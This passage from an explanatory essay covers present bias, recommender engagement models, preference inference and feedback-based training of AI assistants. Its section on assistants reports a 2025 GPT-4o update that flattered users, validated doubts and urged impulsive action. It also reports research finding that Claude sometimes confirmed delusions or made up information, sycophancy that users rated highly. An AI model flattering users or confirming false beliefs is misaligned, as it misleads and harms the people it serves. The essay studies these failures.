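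He could find out more by writing for an hour every evening for a month, perhaps with a friend who expects to read the pages. He should note whether he wants to go on while he is writing, and ask himself again a week and a year later. If he then arranges a second month, knowing how the first one felt, we have much better reason to think he wants to write and not only to have written. If he is mostly relieved when the month ends, he can probably give up the novel without losing much.

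## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Martin can test his ambition by writing for a month, but a company that recommends films or videos can't ask every customer to run a similar test. It has to infer what people want mostly from records of what they picked and how long they watched. This is difficult partly because people pick different things for tonight than for next week.

### Films for tonight and films for later

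In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) gave people real choices between highbrow films, such as *Schindler's List*, and lowbrow films, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. According to figures in Laibson (2010), *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, 66% picked a lowbrow film for the same evening, 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

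Present bias would produce this pattern if people enjoy a comedy mostly on the night but get part of a drama's value later.

The experiment also confirmed that people who choose several films at once tend to pick a mixture, so some may have picked a drama for Wednesday only because they had a comedy for tonight. But a wish for variety doesn't obviously explain why even fewer people chose lowbrow films for the last date. The researchers end by asking whether people come closer to what they "really" want when they choose in advance or one film at a time.

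Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post, kept an ordered list of films to rent later and then decided each evening which of the DVDs at home to watch. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 of these customers over four months. Everyone paid a flat fee to have three films at a time and could keep them as long as they liked.

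The researchers scored each film on a scale from "want" (mainly short-term value) to "should" (mainly long-term value), using ratings that 145 volunteers gave to 500 of the films. Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. On average, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, although these films are near opposite ends of the scale. Customers who had rented two films in a row returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% if it was less of one. The true effect may be larger, because some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived.

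Someone might also keep a documentary for weeks because she is rarely in the mood for one and likes to have it ready when she is. Milkman and colleagues reply that customers with more rental experience showed less of this delay, and people would have no reason to unlearn a sensible habit. But experience might also teach people how often the mood comes, so this evidence isn't decisive. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 121 people why they had watched such films out of order. About 65% said the "want" film was simply more appealing at the time, and 31% said they were saving the other for the right mood, so both explanations are probably true of some people.

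These effects suggest that a company would seldom be far wrong about which DVDs people want if it went only by what they watched first. But the DVD customers had made a list in advance, whereas people on a feed of short videos usually choose nothing beforehand, and the next video may start by itself.

### When more watching means less value

Suppose a guest at a party eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain how a video platform can make its users worse off even if its only goal is to make them happy. The paper's model leaves out advertising and profit, so any harm in the model comes from misreading what people do.

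In the model, a user has two decision-making systems. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and system 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current video. The user watches one video after another, and four numbers determine how the session goes:

- *v* is the average value of a video to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what system 2 could have gained by doing something else instead.
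- *q* is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

Until system 2 has had enough, the user gains *v* − *W* from each video. After that the videos are worth nothing to her, but she goes on losing *W* on each one until system 1 loses interest. On average, this gives

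session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if it expects the value to be negative.

Suppose Ana opens a video app where *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. She wants to watch five videos on average, and the session would be worth 5 to her without system 1. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

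| Moreishness (p) | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 if she came, but she stays away | −4 if she came |

The platform can measure how long Ana's sessions last but not how much she values them. If it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users, it will keep raising *p* until her sessions are worth nothing to her, and if it raises *p* any further, she will quit. This could explain why the people who delete an app are often those who used it most.

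Longer sessions can also be worth more to the user. If the platform instead found videos that held system 2's interest longer, with *q* at 0.875 and *p* at 0, Ana would again watch eight videos on average. The session would then be worth 8 to her, compared with 2 when *p* was 0.75. Someone who looked only at average session length could not tell the two cases apart.

Moreishness is not always bad either, because videos that hook people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 that the platform adds to *p*. The session is then worth 5 to Ana when *p* is 0, 6 when *p* is 0.5, and 5 again when *p* is 0.75. Up to a point, a platform that pursued longer sessions would therefore benefit her.

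Engagement can mislead even when nothing tempts Ana. If the platform replaces one short, useful lesson with a long series, system 2 may stay longer but get less from each video. For example, eight videos with a *v* of 1.5 are worth 4 to her in total, which is less than she got from five with a *v* of 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the best content, it must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest longer while giving less value per video. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves users almost as well as possible.

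The model assumes that system 2 knows what a visit will be worth. If Ana thinks *p* is 0.75 when it is really 0.9, she expects to gain 2 from each visit but actually loses 4, so she may keep coming back. People in the phone experiment predicted their own use fairly accurately, so this assumption may be more realistic for apps than for gyms.

A platform could learn more by asking people how long they meant to stay. If Ana says five videos and watches eight, the three extra videos imply a *p* of 0.75. The platform could also suggest a break and see whether people leave at once, or check whether longer sessions come with fewer visitors. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted time, since people who never open the app spend no unwanted time on it.

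These methods estimate system 2's preferences, but they don't establish that those preferences are right. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they are, much as the long-run criterion assumes that β should be 1.

### Teaching an algorithm what one wants

Ana could also try to train the algorithm herself by refusing videos she doesn't want it to recommend. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this would take. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to start watching something and system 1 decides how long to continue. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep the user watching longest. Each time she accepts or refuses a recommendation, it updates its estimate of what kind of user she is.

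Suppose the algorithm can offer Ana comedy clips or Portuguese clips. Comedy keeps her watching longer, but a Portuguese clip is worth 10 to her and a comedy clip only 8. If she accepts everything, the algorithm will keep offering comedy. If she refuses comedy, she gives up 8 now in the hope of gaining an extra 2 from every later recommendation.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Shirali measures this by an effective horizon of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight she gives each recommendation relative to the one before. When most of the audience prefers comedy, she will refuse it only if

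effective horizon > value of Portuguese / (value of Portuguese − value of comedy)

Here the threshold is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 recommendations, so δ must be above 0.8. With a shorter horizon, she accepts the comedy every time and the algorithm keeps recommending it. If comedy were worth 9 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 10, and if it were worth 5, just over 2 would be enough. So the algorithm is hardest to teach when the tempting content is nearly as good as what she wants, although that is also when she loses least if she fails. Teaching it is easier if enough other users share her interests.

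A button for showing disinterest can lower the threshold, even if clicking it is a small nuisance. Ana can click it each time comedy appears and still watch some of the clips, instead of having to refuse comedy altogether to make her interests clear. Suppose comedy holds her attention twice as long as Portuguese and the nuisance of a click is 1 unit. By Shirali's formula, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps much less when the tempting content is far more absorbing. If comedy held her attention ten times as long, the threshold would fall only to 4.85, even if the nuisance of a click were just 0.5.

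Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. The model also has system 2 decide whether to start, but Ana often gives in at that point. Real feedback buttons have been less useful than the theory might suggest. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which people seldom used controls such as "not interested", and other work suggesting that negative feedback has limited effect on YouTube's recommendations.

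### Working backwards from biased choices

If Ana can't easily send clearer signals, software might interpret her existing choices better by allowing for her biases. This idea predates the engagement models and comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's aims from their behaviour so that a machine can act on those aims. The usual methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes.

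Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people's mistakes are often systematic. Software that treats these mistakes as random could predict a reluctant smoker's behaviour well but still get the smoker's values wrong.

In their example, Alice is walking to dinner. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. This makes little sense if she prefers doughnuts, since another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, or if she prefers the café and has no trouble resisting doughnuts. But it is what a naive person with Ainslie's hyperbolic discounting would do if she preferred the café from a distance. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the shop.

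Evans and colleagues wrote a program that starts with many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and foresight. It calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed route and gives more weight to those who fit best. In one test, the observed person chose doughnuts on two evenings and the café on one, and the program calculated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the evening at the café only as noise.

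A probability of 0.59 is only a little better than even, and three meals are too little evidence for a much stronger conclusion. The program also has to account for mistaken beliefs. If Beth's longer route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have taken it to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

People interpret such behaviour in a similar way. Evans and colleagues asked 120 participants to explain the routes, and the participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. However, the participants had already seen both women go to the café on earlier evenings, which made those explanations more natural.

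### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The program could recognise temptation because its designers had specified what counts as temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that software can't identify people's weaknesses from their behaviour alone, however much of it is observed.

They divide a person into a set of aims and a planner, which is whatever turns those aims into actions and includes all the person's biases. Suppose a system already knew what Ana would do in every possible situation. It could explain her behaviour in several ways:

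- She wants to learn Portuguese, and her planner gives in to nearby videos.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always gets it for her.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.
- She has no aims at all, and her planner produces the same behaviour regardless.

All four predict the same actions, so we cannot decide between them by observing more. More generally, any aims are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

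When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By this measure, the sensible account of Ana is more complex than the account on which she wants whatever she does. The program for the sensible account has to specify both her aims and her weaknesses, while the other needs only a description of her behaviour and the rule "do what scores highest now". A program can also reverse both the aims and the planner of the sensible account with very little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana is for or against learning Portuguese.

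The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit this part of their argument to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Still, it would be odd for a judgement about what Ana wants to depend on the choice of programming language.

The argument leaves open the possibility that we can know what other people want. People judge each other to be irrational all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", assumptions about aims or planning that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. Evans and colleagues made one when they treated Alice's steep discounting as a bias rather than part of what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues made another when they took system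 2's preferences to be what a person really wants.

Asking Ana what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior we have to interpret. It is evidence of her aims only if we assume that she knows them and is answering honestly. That assumption is often sensible, but not when an aspiration is only for show.

Later work has mostly looked for weaker assumptions or better ways to use them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examined whether software could learn people's biases from data. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) is about separating people's goals from their beliefs, the difficulty that the closed noodle shop illustrates. As its title indicates, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) describes bias as an advantage as well as a problem. Alice's choice shows how bias could help.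 If she had walked straight to the café and eaten there, we would know only that she preferred it. Because she set out for the café and then gave in, we can also infer that she doesn't prefer it by much, but only if we are right about her bias.

### Feeds that ask people what they want

Some feeds let people say what they want to see instead of inferring it from what they watch, but people often forget about these tools or don't set them up. According to Barua and colleagues, only a small fraction of users build their own feeds on platforms that allow it.

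Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, was designed to require less initiative. A user names what she wants to see more of or avoid. While she scrolls, Compass occasionally prompts her to say whether a video fits what she meant, and suggests new preferences based on what she has watched or disliked. If the feed drifts away from her stated preferences, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more like them. It can also insert or remove videos directly.

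Barua and colleagues tested Compass over ten days with 15 people, mostly young adults recruited through personal contacts. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a simpler version where they could state the same kinds of preferences but had to open a separate page to revise them or adjust the feed again. Each person did up to five half-hour sessions.

| Measure | Compass (8 people) | Simpler version (7 people) |
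|---|---|---|
| Share of feed matching what they asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times they refined a preference, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rating of their control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The first is not surprising, because Compass puts matching videos into the feed. The second is more informative, because people could have skipped those videos but gave them more than their share of the time. But Compass made no clear difference to how much people saw of what they had asked to avoid.

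The simpler version shows why asking people once may not be enough. Its seven users created about as many preferences as the Compass users did, but they made only one refinement in total, and one person forgot that the tool existed. They told it to adjust their feeds fewer than two times on average, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well.

The study had so few participants that it could detect only large effects. Compass users rated their time as better spent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups could state preferences, so the study didn't compare Compass with an ordinary feed.

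Many of the preferences were also for topics people enjoy, such as "Beatles History" and "New York Restaurants", and had little to do with long-term goals. Ana could use Compass to fill her feed with Portuguese clips, but she might have wanted to close the app and study. Because participants had agreed to half-hour sessions, the study couldn't show whether a feed closer to their stated preferences would have helped them stop sooner.

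## Momentary approval and later judgement of AI assistants

A company that runs a video feed has to infer what people want from what they watch, but a company that trains an AI assistant can also ask users to rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, or to say which of two answers they prefer. However, people usually give this feedback right after reading an answer, before they have acted on it.

Someone who approves of an answer and later thinks less of it may have a present bias, in which case she would have chosen a different answer in advance. She may have predicted wrongly, for example by expecting advice to work when it didn't. Or she may have judged different things each time, such as how pleasant the answer was to read and then how useful it was.

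### How ratings shape an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and trains it on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like it.

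People can't rate every answer a model writes during training. Companies therefore often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. Just before a release, OpenAI also gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and compares their ratings and patterns of use with those for the old version.

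Suppose Ana tells her assistant on Tuesday that she skipped Monday's Portuguese lesson. It could reply that everyone needs a rest and she is doing wonderfully, or it could suggest practising for ten minutes now. If people in her position usually give the comforting reply a thumbs up, training on their ratings will make such replies more common, even if most of them would have asked on Sunday to be pushed to practise.

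### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI initially judged that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The explanation is plausible, since users can give agreeable answers higher ratings, but OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the other changes.

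OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its initial statement, reproduced in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results look good.

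Users' ratings and experts' impressions disagreed here, and the experts turned out to be the better guide. But we don't know whether the users in the A/B test came to regret their approval, or whether some went on enjoying the flattery, because OpenAI didn't report what they thought of the same answers a week later.

### Conversations that people liked at the time

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of regret in ordinary use of the AI assistant Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' messages.

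Each conversation was rated from "none" to "severe" for three ways it might undermine the user's own judgement, and severe cases were rare. In a mild case, Claude might fail to correct a mistaken statistic, or a user might ask whether to send a message now.

| Risk to the user | What counts as severe | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
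| Borrowed value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type of risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

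These figures measure the risk of harm, not actual harm. A patient who relies on a doctor also hands over some judgement, often sensibly. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that Claude was not pressuring people. Users asked it what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer without much resistance.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for every type of risk. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had adopted a judgement or taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

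False beliefs were the exception, because people who had apparently adopted one and acted on it still gave more thumbs up than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them went on believing it. A company that waited a month before asking these users for a rating might therefore get the same thumbs up.

The other results do not establish that people approved in the moment and regretted it later. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings of different conversations, not ratings of the same conversation at two times. They also often relied on expressions of regret to identify people who had acted against their values, so these people's low ratings are hardly surprising. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would probably not have been counted, and neither would someone who regretted it but never told Claude.

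When people regretted sending a message, the more natural explanation seems to be that they mispredicted its effect, since they presumably thought it would help. But some may have given in to an urge to send something angry that they would have ruled out the day before. The conversations rarely include what the person wanted beforehand, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would encourage risky answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of risky answers. The model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so it didn't simply reproduce users' apparent taste for risky conversations, but it didn't correct for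 it either.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only Claude, and only one conversation at a time. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less risky answer to the same question. The classifier also makes mistakes. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

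### Whether people reward what they say they value

Even without regret, people might reward answers that don't match their stated priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for such a gap in a public dataset covering 1,396 people. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an assistant be factual, helpful, safe, creative and well written, present different viewpoints, and reflect their own values. Each then held up to seven conversations. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 scored answers from 21 models.

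If people's priorities guide their scores, someone who cares more about facts should favour factual answers more strongly. To test this, the researchers first had a computer count the numbers and capitalised words per 100 words as a measure of how factual an answer was. With measures like this for all seven qualities, people's priorities made almost no difference to what they rewarded (0.09 points on average, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

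Length mattered much more, although the survey hadn't asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same message scored 5.6 points higher, with the other measured features held constant. This could mean that people say they want facts but reward padding.

But counting numbers and capital letters is a poor way to measure how factual an answer is. Participants saw little connection between the two, and tended to find longer answers more factual. Chen and colleagues therefore used other participants' ratings of how factual they had found the model that wrote the answer. On this measure, people who cared more about a quality did give higher scores to answers from models that were strong in it. The average effect was 0.93, and it disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

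People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

Much of the apparent gap between what people say and the ratings they give may therefore be due to poor measurement, as in some studies of exercise. Limited self-knowledge may still contribute. The better measure averages many people's impressions, which makes it more reliable regardless of how well they know themselves. But the data don't support weak will as an explanation, because they don't record whether any answer had drawbacks or benefits that people would feel only later.

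A general model with no information about the individual correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's stated priorities didn't improve its accuracy. The most useful personal information, such as what they had written about earlier conversations, added only about 0.13 percentage points.

The scores date from late 2023, when the median answer in the dataset was only 57 words long. People who preferred longer answers then may not want longer answers from today's assistants. The participants were also paid to rate answers in short sessions, and most had no reason to act on what they read.

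### Better work now and less learning later

Students who use AI have reason to care about both the work they hand in and what they can do without help. Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared these outcomes in a trial with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarise the results, which appear below with those of two newer studies.

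| Study | While students had AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% better at practice problems | 17% worse on the exam than students who never had AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Better at practice problems | Less harm than with unrestricted GPT-4, but no clear gain |
| Liu and colleagues (2026), three experiments | Better at mathematics and reading | Less persistent, and worse at the tasks |
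| Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Essays rated 0.34 standard deviations higher | Test scores 0.28 standard deviations higher the same day and 0.21 a week later |

The last result points the other way, and it comes from an ordinary chatbot rather than one designed for teaching. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the computer rooms could use AI. Without help, all the students then took a test, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay. Those who had been allowed AI did better each time and also enjoyed the work more.

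How students used the chatbot may explain some of the difference from the mathematics trial. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things, and they spent more time reading and less time writing. Only 9% mainly had it write for them. This group's first essays were good, but a week later their advantage had gone. This fits the idea that direct answers harm learning and explanations help it. But the group was probably only about seven people, and since they had chosen to work that way, they might have learned less than the others anyway.

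Everyone in this experiment also had the same amount of time, so the experiment can't show whether AI leads students to stop studying sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* suggests that it does. It found, in millions of records from a commercial learning platform, that students spent less time on mathematics problems after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or not, so this evidence is less direct than a trial's.

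Guided help has also done well in some other trials. Kestin and colleagues found that a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains among physics undergraduates than an active-learning class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools in which an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors, although a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it.

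These trials show that the quality of students' work while they have AI is a poor guide to what they are learning. They don't show that students are present-biased, because in most of them the researchers decided who got which kind of help, so students never had to choose between an easy answer now and more knowledge later. Even a student who chooses the easy answer may not be present-biased, since she may only want to finish her homework and have no wish to learn mathematics.

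Contractor and Reyes's experiment also shows little sign of misprediction. When students who had been allowed to use AI estimated how much it had changed their test scores, their average estimate was close to the measured effect. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it were too optimistic about its effect. Researchers could test for present bias by letting students choose between full solutions and hints, once in advance and again halfway through a difficult problem.

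### Who wanted quick answers

Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, did let people compare the two styles. They asked 24 people who make charts and other data visualisations to bring one of their own and discuss it for ten minutes with each of two chatbots. One was an ordinary version of ChatGPT. The other, DesignMentor, asked about their goals, pointed out problems and gave hints before it offered a solution.

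Participants rated DesignMentor 4.16 out of 5 for making them aware of their own design decisions, compared with 2.92 for ordinary ChatGPT. They also found it somewhat more effortful, though that difference could be due to chance. Their preference between the two depended mainly on their stage in the design process. Everyone who was still exploring ideas preferred DesignMentor, as did 91% of those developing a design, but 64% of those evaluating a finished one preferred ordinary ChatGPT. Ahn and colleagues found no statistically significant link between preference and job or expertise, although experts leaned more towards quick answers than novices did.

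One participant called it a waste of time to explain everything to a chatbot and said, "I just wanted answers." The same person would have welcomed such a discussion with teammates while still designing the chart. Someone with a finished chart has less use for questions about its purpose. The preference for quick answers therefore looks more like a response to the task than present bias, and most people at the earlier stages preferred the chatbot that made them think.

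The groups were very small. The percentages correspond to 10 people out of 11 and 7 out of 11, which leaves only two who were still exploring. Ahn and colleagues didn't check whether anyone's later charts improved, so we can't tell whether those who wanted quick answers were right about what would help them. People who volunteered for a ten-minute session may also be more patient with questions than they would be at work with a deadline.

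### Asking again later

If people's first reactions to an answer can mislead, a company could ask them again once they have used it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* and have built a browser extension, BITE, to do it. When someone asks a chatbot about a subject such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks them to rate the answer. If they later open an email that seems related, such as a hotel booking, BITE shows them the answer again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

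Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. The average change was a fall of 0.38 on a five-point scale. Ratings of clarity fell in 29 cases and never rose, but with so few people even this wasn't statistically significant.

Trust was the only one of the five qualities to show a statistically significant fall, and only barely (p = 0.045). If none of the five had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be more than one in five. The result justifies a larger study but is not a reliable estimate of how much people's opinions change.

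Interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another described a case outside the rated conversations, in which they followed a recipe that had looked useful but needed help from YouTube to finish it. Some people raised their ratings, including one who had read several papers in the meantime and decided that an answer was more accurate than it had first seemed.

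These people had learned something new, so their preferences weren't time-inconsistent. They had overestimated or underestimated an answer, and later ratings are well suited to catching this kind of misprediction. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that hindsight may also have affected the ratings, and that an email doesn't prove anyone had acted on the advice. The questions may also have changed people's opinions, since one participant said that answering them repeatedly had made the chatbot's flattery more obvious.

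Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, propose that researchers follow users for much longer and measure changes in their lives, such as whether they become lonelier or more dependent on the assistant. Developers could then train assistants to improve these outcomes. The paper has no results of its own, but it describes trials lasting three to twelve weeks. Such trials are difficult to run because people drop out and may behave differently when they know their conversations are being recorded. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found any discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

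Later judgements aren't always right either, because regret also depends on when researchers ask about it. Later ratings alone can't show present bias, because they don't record what people wanted beforehand.

A better test would be to ask Ana on Sunday whether she would want the comforting reply or the push if she skipped a lesson, offer her both on Tuesday, and ask her again a week later. If she chose the push on Sunday, comfort on Tuesday and the push again the following week, without having learned anything new, that would be good evidence of present bias. If she chose comfort even on Sunday, and regretted it only after finding that it had led her to give up Portuguese, she would have mispredicted its effect. Participants in these studies were never asked to choose in advance between particular answers they would later receive.

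## What the record predicts about people served by an AI that follows momentary choices

Suppose Ana relies on an AI that follows momentary choices, and it keeps getting better at giving her what she asks for. An optimist might say that she needn't worry, because an AI that gives people what they want will also help them improve. People want videos and snacks, but they also want to be fitter, kinder and better educated. Many have second-order desires too, like Ana, who wants her desire to study to be the one that moves her.

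The optimist is right that such desires are real. But the assistant responds only to what Ana picks, asks for or approves. At eight on Monday she may want as much as ever to be someone who studies, and still ask for something funny to watch. A critic could therefore reply:

1. When the moment of choice comes, people's aspirations often lose to something more immediate.
2. The AI acts on what people choose at that moment.
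3. It makes immediate pleasures better and cheaper.
4. Few people restrict their own later choices.
5. So people served by such an AI will develop more slowly than they would without it.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the same AI may also make studying easier. Some premises are much better supported than others.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that people often fail to do what they aspire to. But they carry out about half of their intentions, and some of the failures happen because they change their minds or meet obstacles.

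The AI follows momentary choices by definition, and these include choices to plan ahead. If Ana asks on Sunday for a study plan, the assistant writes one. The critic has to show that the choices she makes when she could be watching videos will count for more than the ones she makes in advance. For learning they probably will, because she can't do the studying in advance and has to choose it when the videos are also available.

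Although few people will risk their own money to restrict their later choices, most of those in the phone experiment accepted free, flexible limits. An AI could make such limits very easy to set, but an assistant that always follows the latest request can't enforce them. If Ana tells it on Sunday to refuse her any videos on Monday evening, and on Monday tells it to forget what she said, it will obey. Sunday's instruction would then be only a reminder, and she would need a separate program to hold her to her plan.

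The premise that pleasures will get better and cheaper is a plausible forecast, but the effect on Ana depends on how much they improve compared with how much easier it becomes to study.

### One evening with a coach and better entertainment

Suppose Ana has a live Portuguese class at eight on Monday that she can't make up later. The class will bring her 8 units of future benefit, but her β is 0.75, so when class starts she values that benefit at 6. She attends only if the effort of attending and the pleasure she gives up total no more than 6.

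| Situation | Effort | Pleasure given up | Total | Does she attend? | What the evening is worth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 3 | 7 | No | 3, from the videos |
| An AI coach makes the class easier | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes | 6, from the class (8 − 2) |
| The coach stays, and AI improves the entertainment | 2 | 5 | 7 | No | 5, from the entertainment |

The total is below 8 in every row, so by the long-run criterion Ana should always attend. Present bias changes what she does only when the total is between 6 and 8, because she goes anyway if it is lower and is right to stay at home if it is higher. In this model, she can lose at most 2 units in an evening to her bias, or at most 0.9 with the β of 0.888 from the Berkeley experiment.

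In the last row, Ana learns no more than she did without AI, but her evening is worth 5 instead of 3. People can therefore develop more slowly and still be better off, at least if the entertainment is as good as it is attractive. If AI has only made it harder to stop watching, as with Kleinberg and colleagues' "moreish" videos, the entertainment might attract Ana as strongly as a pleasure of 5 but still be worth only 3 to her. Then she gains nothing from the improvement and loses 3 units by missing the class.

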